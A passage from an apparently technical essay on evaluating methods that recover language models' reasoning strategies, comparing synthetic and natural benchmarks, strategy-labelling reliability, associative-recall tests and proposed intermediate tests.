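The central test reuses one z on two problems, so it is unreliable when the strategy suits only one of them. A z that stands for "use coordinates" may work well on a triangle problem but mean nothing for a question about prime factors. Liang and colleagues found that humans and models differed most in geometry, where humans favoured constructions and models favoured coordinates, and that their strategies were much closer in algebra and number theory. Evaluators would have to restrict the test to pairs of problems where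 the strategy applies to both, and they would have to judge by hand whether it does.

Even a strategy that applies to a problem may not help the model that uses it. Liang and colleagues gave two small reasoning models one strategy at a time as a hint, and found that strategies common in successful solutions did not necessarily raise accuracy. Casework and coordinate methods often worked better when they came from a model's solution, whereas similar triangles and prime factorisation worked better when they came from a human's. A value of z could therefore select a strategy reliably and still lower accuracy, so evaluators should report accuracy separately for each value.

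Finally, a method may fail on natural problems because the base model never had the strategies, a possibility the synthetic benchmark rules out. Asking the model for several solutions shows what it can do on request, but the request changes its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 solved eight of Yang and colleagues' problems only when asked for a single solution, and one only when asked for several. The mixture of strategies measured with the several-solution prompt therefore differs from the one z would have to separate in ordinary use.

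### Labels for natural solutions

In Yang and colleagues' study, the number of distinct strategies ranged from 110 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 184 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these counts depend on how the coders divided solutions into strategies.

One problem asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. The human solutions use two strategies:

- Arrange all nine cubes and remove the last one. Each tower comes from exactly one arrangement, so the answer is 9!/(2!·3!·4!) = 1,260.
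- Split into cases by the colour of the unused cube, which gives 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260.

GPT-5.4 instead started with all 6,561 colourings of eight cubes, subtracted those with too many cubes of one colour, and corrected for double counting. The coders classified this method, complementary counting, as casework because the two are grouped together in the reference list. Another reader could reasonably call it a third strategy, and the problem itself gives no basis for choosing between these classifications.

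Two AI systems, GPT-5.4 and a Gemini Flash model, coded the solutions and chose the same strategy label 85.4% of the time. Humans settled the disagreements and also checked 261 of the labels on which the two systems had agreed, choosing the same label in 84.7% of cases. In a similar sample, humans agreed with the systems about whether a solution was valid 99.6% of the time. Agreement between two AI coders is therefore good evidence that a solution is valid, but much weaker evidence about which strategy it uses. GPT-5.4 was also one of the four models tested, so it coded its own solutions.

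Labeling errors at this rate would keep even a perfect model from scoring high on any test of recovery. Suppose z fully determines which of three equally common strategies a trace uses, but each label is right only 85% of the time, with errors split equally between the other two strategies. If the errors are independent, two traces with the same z get matching labels with probability 0.85² + 0.075² + 0.075² ≈ 0.73, so the perfect model scores only 0.60 after correction for chance. The errors matter less for the totals of distinct strategies, because some will cancel out.

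Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, categorize reasoning steps without predefined labels. They collected 430,122 sentences from the written reasoning of language models, averaged the activations over each sentence, and used a small sparse autoencoder, limited to between 5 and 50 features, to sort the sentences into categories. Each category represents a single kind of step, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach, so it is narrower than a strategy for a whole problem.

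Venhoff and colleagues had no true labels, so they used a language model both to describe each category and to score the result. The scores measured how well the model could sort sentences using the descriptions, how confident it was and how different the categories seemed. They concluded that 10 to 20 categories were enough, but acknowledge that they have not validated the scores against human judgement. A set of categories could score well because its descriptions are clear to a language model, even if the categories don't match the divisions in the network's computation.

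They also derived vectors from the categories and added them to the activations of ordinary language models, using a model trained for reasoning to select when to apply each one. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 37.8% to 63.4%, compared with 83.4% for the reasoning model. The vectors are clearly useful, but Venhoff and colleagues expect that other ways of grouping the sentences would have worked about as well, so the gain is not evidence for these particular categories. Running the same clustering on Altabaa and Lafferty's traces would let an evaluator check whether the groups correspond to the strategy or only to the position in the trace.

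### Whether synthetic and natural tests agree

If synthetic tests measured the same ability as natural ones, they should rank models in a similar order. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) checked this for compositional generalisation, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. The researchers trained six kinds of model on two synthetic and two human-written datasets, which they split into training and test examples in 18 ways.

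Their measure of agreement is Kendall's τ. Six models form 15 pairs, and for each pair we can ask whether two tests put the same model ahead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If two tests agree on 12 pairs and disagree on 3, τ is 9/15, or 0.6. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2:

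| Tests compared | Average τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| same test, different seeds | 0.76 | 88% |
| two natural tests | 0.54 | 77% |
| two synthetic tests | 0.22 | 61% |
| one natural, one synthetic | 0.19 | 60% |

A synthetic test was thus only slightly better than a coin flip at predicting which of two models would do better on a natural test. It was hardly better at predicting which would do better on another synthetic test.

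Some of the disagreement probably comes from tests that were too hard to separate most of the models. Eight of the ten synthetic tests come from SCAN, a dataset in which models translate commands such as "turn left after jump twice" into actions. In one of them, the pretrained model T5 scored 95.0% and the other five models scored between 0 and 0.4%. Those five form 10 of the 15 pairs of models, so differences of less than half a percentage point decided most of the ranking. The natural datasets also resemble each other more closely than the synthetic ones do, because both ask models to turn questions into database queries and Sun and colleagues divided both in the same four ways. The figures are a good reason to distrust a single synthetic ranking, but they don't show that the rankings disagree because the synthetic tasks are artificial.

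In a larger and more recent comparison, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and examined what made two benchmarks rank models alike. A shared scoring format predicted agreement more strongly than a shared concept such as reasoning or refusal, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they classified format only by whether a language model did the scoring, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted higher agreement.

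Results on two strategy benchmarks might therefore agree largely because both use rigid traces and exact parsers. If a method did well on Altabaa and Lafferty's benchmark but badly on natural solutions labelled by a language model, the gap could come from the scoring as well as the strategies.

Unfamiliarity with a task can also lower agreement between benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that models ranked differently on two sets of mathematics questions, GSM8K and MathQA, but much more consistently after each model had adapted to the task. Training on synthetic tasks doesn't reliably help with real ones. *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment* (2025) found a correlation of −0.336 between accuracy on synthetic graph problems and average performance on real-world tasks.

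### Synthetic tests that predicted real differences

The best counterexample comes from *associative recall*, the ability to retrieve information from earlier in a text. After reading "Tim Rice" once, a model should expect "Rice" the next time it reads "Tim". In the standard synthetic test, the model is given a list of symbol pairs, then one symbol from the list, and must produce that symbol's partner. By 2023, some networks without attention solved this test perfectly, and their designers took that as a sign that the networks would also do well on language.

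In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models on ordinary text and found that those without attention still had higher *perplexity* than those with it. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would leave a model as uncertain about the next token as it actually is, so lower is better. Tokens that completed a repeated, fairly rare pair made up 6.4% of all tokens but accounted for 82% of the gap on average. On these tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41, compared with 3.43 for an attention-free model twenty times its size.

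The synthetic test did not show this difference between the architectures because it was too easy. It asked one question per text, always at the same position, and used fewer than 50 symbols. Arora and colleagues built a harder version with many questions at varying positions and a large vocabulary, and it did show the difference. Their analysis of the new test also suggested adding a small amount of selective attention, which closed 97.4% of the gap on ordinary text. A synthetic task has much better support when it leads to a successful repair on natural data than when it only resembles that data.

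*Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) used small synthetic tasks to choose network designs and trained more than 500 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Scores on the synthetic tasks correlated with perplexity on text when model size and training length suited the available computing power.

According to *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025), some networks had failed the recall test largely because researchers had tried too few learning rates. With a better learning rate, one of them, Mamba, could solve it at a fairly small size. By 2026 the test had become too easy again, and seven models in *Voltic* (2026) scored above 99.8%. *Voltic* separates them with new versions of the test in which some of the stored values change or some of the displayed ones are wrong.

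Agreement can also be low because the natural test measures differences between models poorly. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports differences between architectures as large as 90% against 5% on synthetic tasks, while experiments on real data often show differences of about 2%, which are hard to distinguish from noise. Part 4.2, also titled *Physics of Language Models* (2026), found that after training on web text, nearly every model did no better than random guessing on a simple two-step retrieval task, and a test on which all models score at that level can't confirm or refute a synthetic result.

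Arora and colleagues could measure recall both on synthetic tasks and in natural text because a program can find repeated word pairs in any text. Researchers don't yet have a program that finds every use of a strategy in natural mathematics, and until they have at least a partial substitute, they can't check a synthetic strategy benchmark in the same way.

### Predicting robustness instead

Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, argue that benchmarks such as InterpBench and MIB, which test methods on planted mechanisms and simple controlled tasks, offer limited insight into the most capable models. Their competition therefore starts from hard natural problems. Participants receive an olympiad-level problem and a model that has solved it, and must predict whether the model will still succeed when the problem changes, rather than recover a known component.

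Mathematicians write a small program for each problem to produce altered versions of it. In one example, the program takes the three side lengths of a triangle and computes the answer for any permitted values. If a model solves the original but fails most of the altered versions, its success on that problem counts as non-robust. The plan is to use 180 problems and at least eight models, which gives about 1,200 cases for training and 240 for testing.

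The organisers tried two simple methods on a sample where guessing would be right half the time. A probe on the model's activations reached 58.37% accuracy, with a spread of 7.5 points, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning reached 69.23%, with a spread of 10.13. The probe is barely above chance given its spread. The confidence classifier, however, may be detecting that the model is unsure, which it could do without identifying the strategy.

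A robustness label can't replace a strategy label, though robustness is worth predicting and its labels come from what models do, so no one has to decide where one strategy ends and another begins. Suppose we change the tower problem so that the child uses only seven of the nine cubes. Casework still works, with more cases, and gives 805. Arranging all nine cubes and removing the last two fails, because two leftover cubes of different colours can come in either order, so the method counts some towers twice. A model that reused this method without noticing the double counting would answer 1,260 again. A robustness test would show that the model failed, but we would need the strategy label to explain why.

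Defenders of controlled benchmarks can reply that a method deserves little trust on tasks where the true strategies are unknown if it fails where they are known. The argument is persuasive when the synthetic task is an easier version of the natural one. If an objective can't separate two ways of adding four digits when they are equally common and almost nothing else varies, there is little reason to expect it to separate dozens of overlapping proof techniques. The failure of the standard objective in Altabaa and Lafferty's experiments is therefore a good reason not to use it unchanged on natural mathematics.

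The reply is weaker when a method depends on something the synthetic task removes. A method that asks a model to name its own approach would fail on a network trained only on digits, but it might work on a model trained on mathematics textbooks. Success on a controlled benchmark can also mean very little, as when the attention-free networks solved the old recall test. The success of Altabaa and Lafferty's new objective is a reason to try it on harder tasks.

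### Intermediate tests

Between four-digit sums and olympiad proofs there is room for many tests of increasing difficulty. If each one changes only one or two features, a drop in the score points to a likely cause:

| Test | What it adds | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| longer lists and larger numbers | problems outside the training range | generating program |
| shared format with random separators | features that compete with the strategy | generating program |
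| unequal shares that depend on the problem | a real task for the router | generating program |
| two choices in one solution | combined strategies | generating program |
| ordinary sentences | variation in wording | generating program, with checks after free rewriting |
| school algebra | strategies the experimenter did not train | parser and human checks |
| competition problems | an open list and loosely defined strategies | human coders |

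To test combined strategies, an evaluator could ask a model to add 3, 7, 2 and 8 and write the total in base 4. With three ways to add and three ways to convert, there are nine combinations, and the program records which one it used. The evaluator could then test whether some change in z switches the method of addition without changing the method of conversion. If z instead has a separate, unrelated code for each combination, the number of codes will become unmanageable as solutions get longer.

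School algebra is the most important step, because it is the first test of strategies that a model learned from ordinary text. To solve x² − 6x + 5 = 0, a solver can factor it into (x − 1)(x − 5) = 0, complete the square to get (x − 3)² = 4, or use the quadratic formula. Each method leaves a characteristic line that a parser can recognise in many layouts, so these lines could help identify strategies as repeated word pairs helped identify recall. Some equations favour particular methods. For example, x² − 6x + 7 = 0 has no whole-number factors, but completing the square gives (x − 3)² = 2 at once. A technique for recovering strategies would have to cope with some being more frequent than others and some suiting particular problems better, though most of the strategy labels could still be checked.

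Researchers would need to group competition problems so that each label means the same thing throughout a group. One group might contain counting problems that can all be solved either by casework or by matching each object to exactly one arrangement. At least two people should label each trace independently, so that the evaluator can estimate how often the labels are wrong. If they are wrong as often as in the earlier example, perfect recovery of the strategies would get a corrected score of only 0.60.
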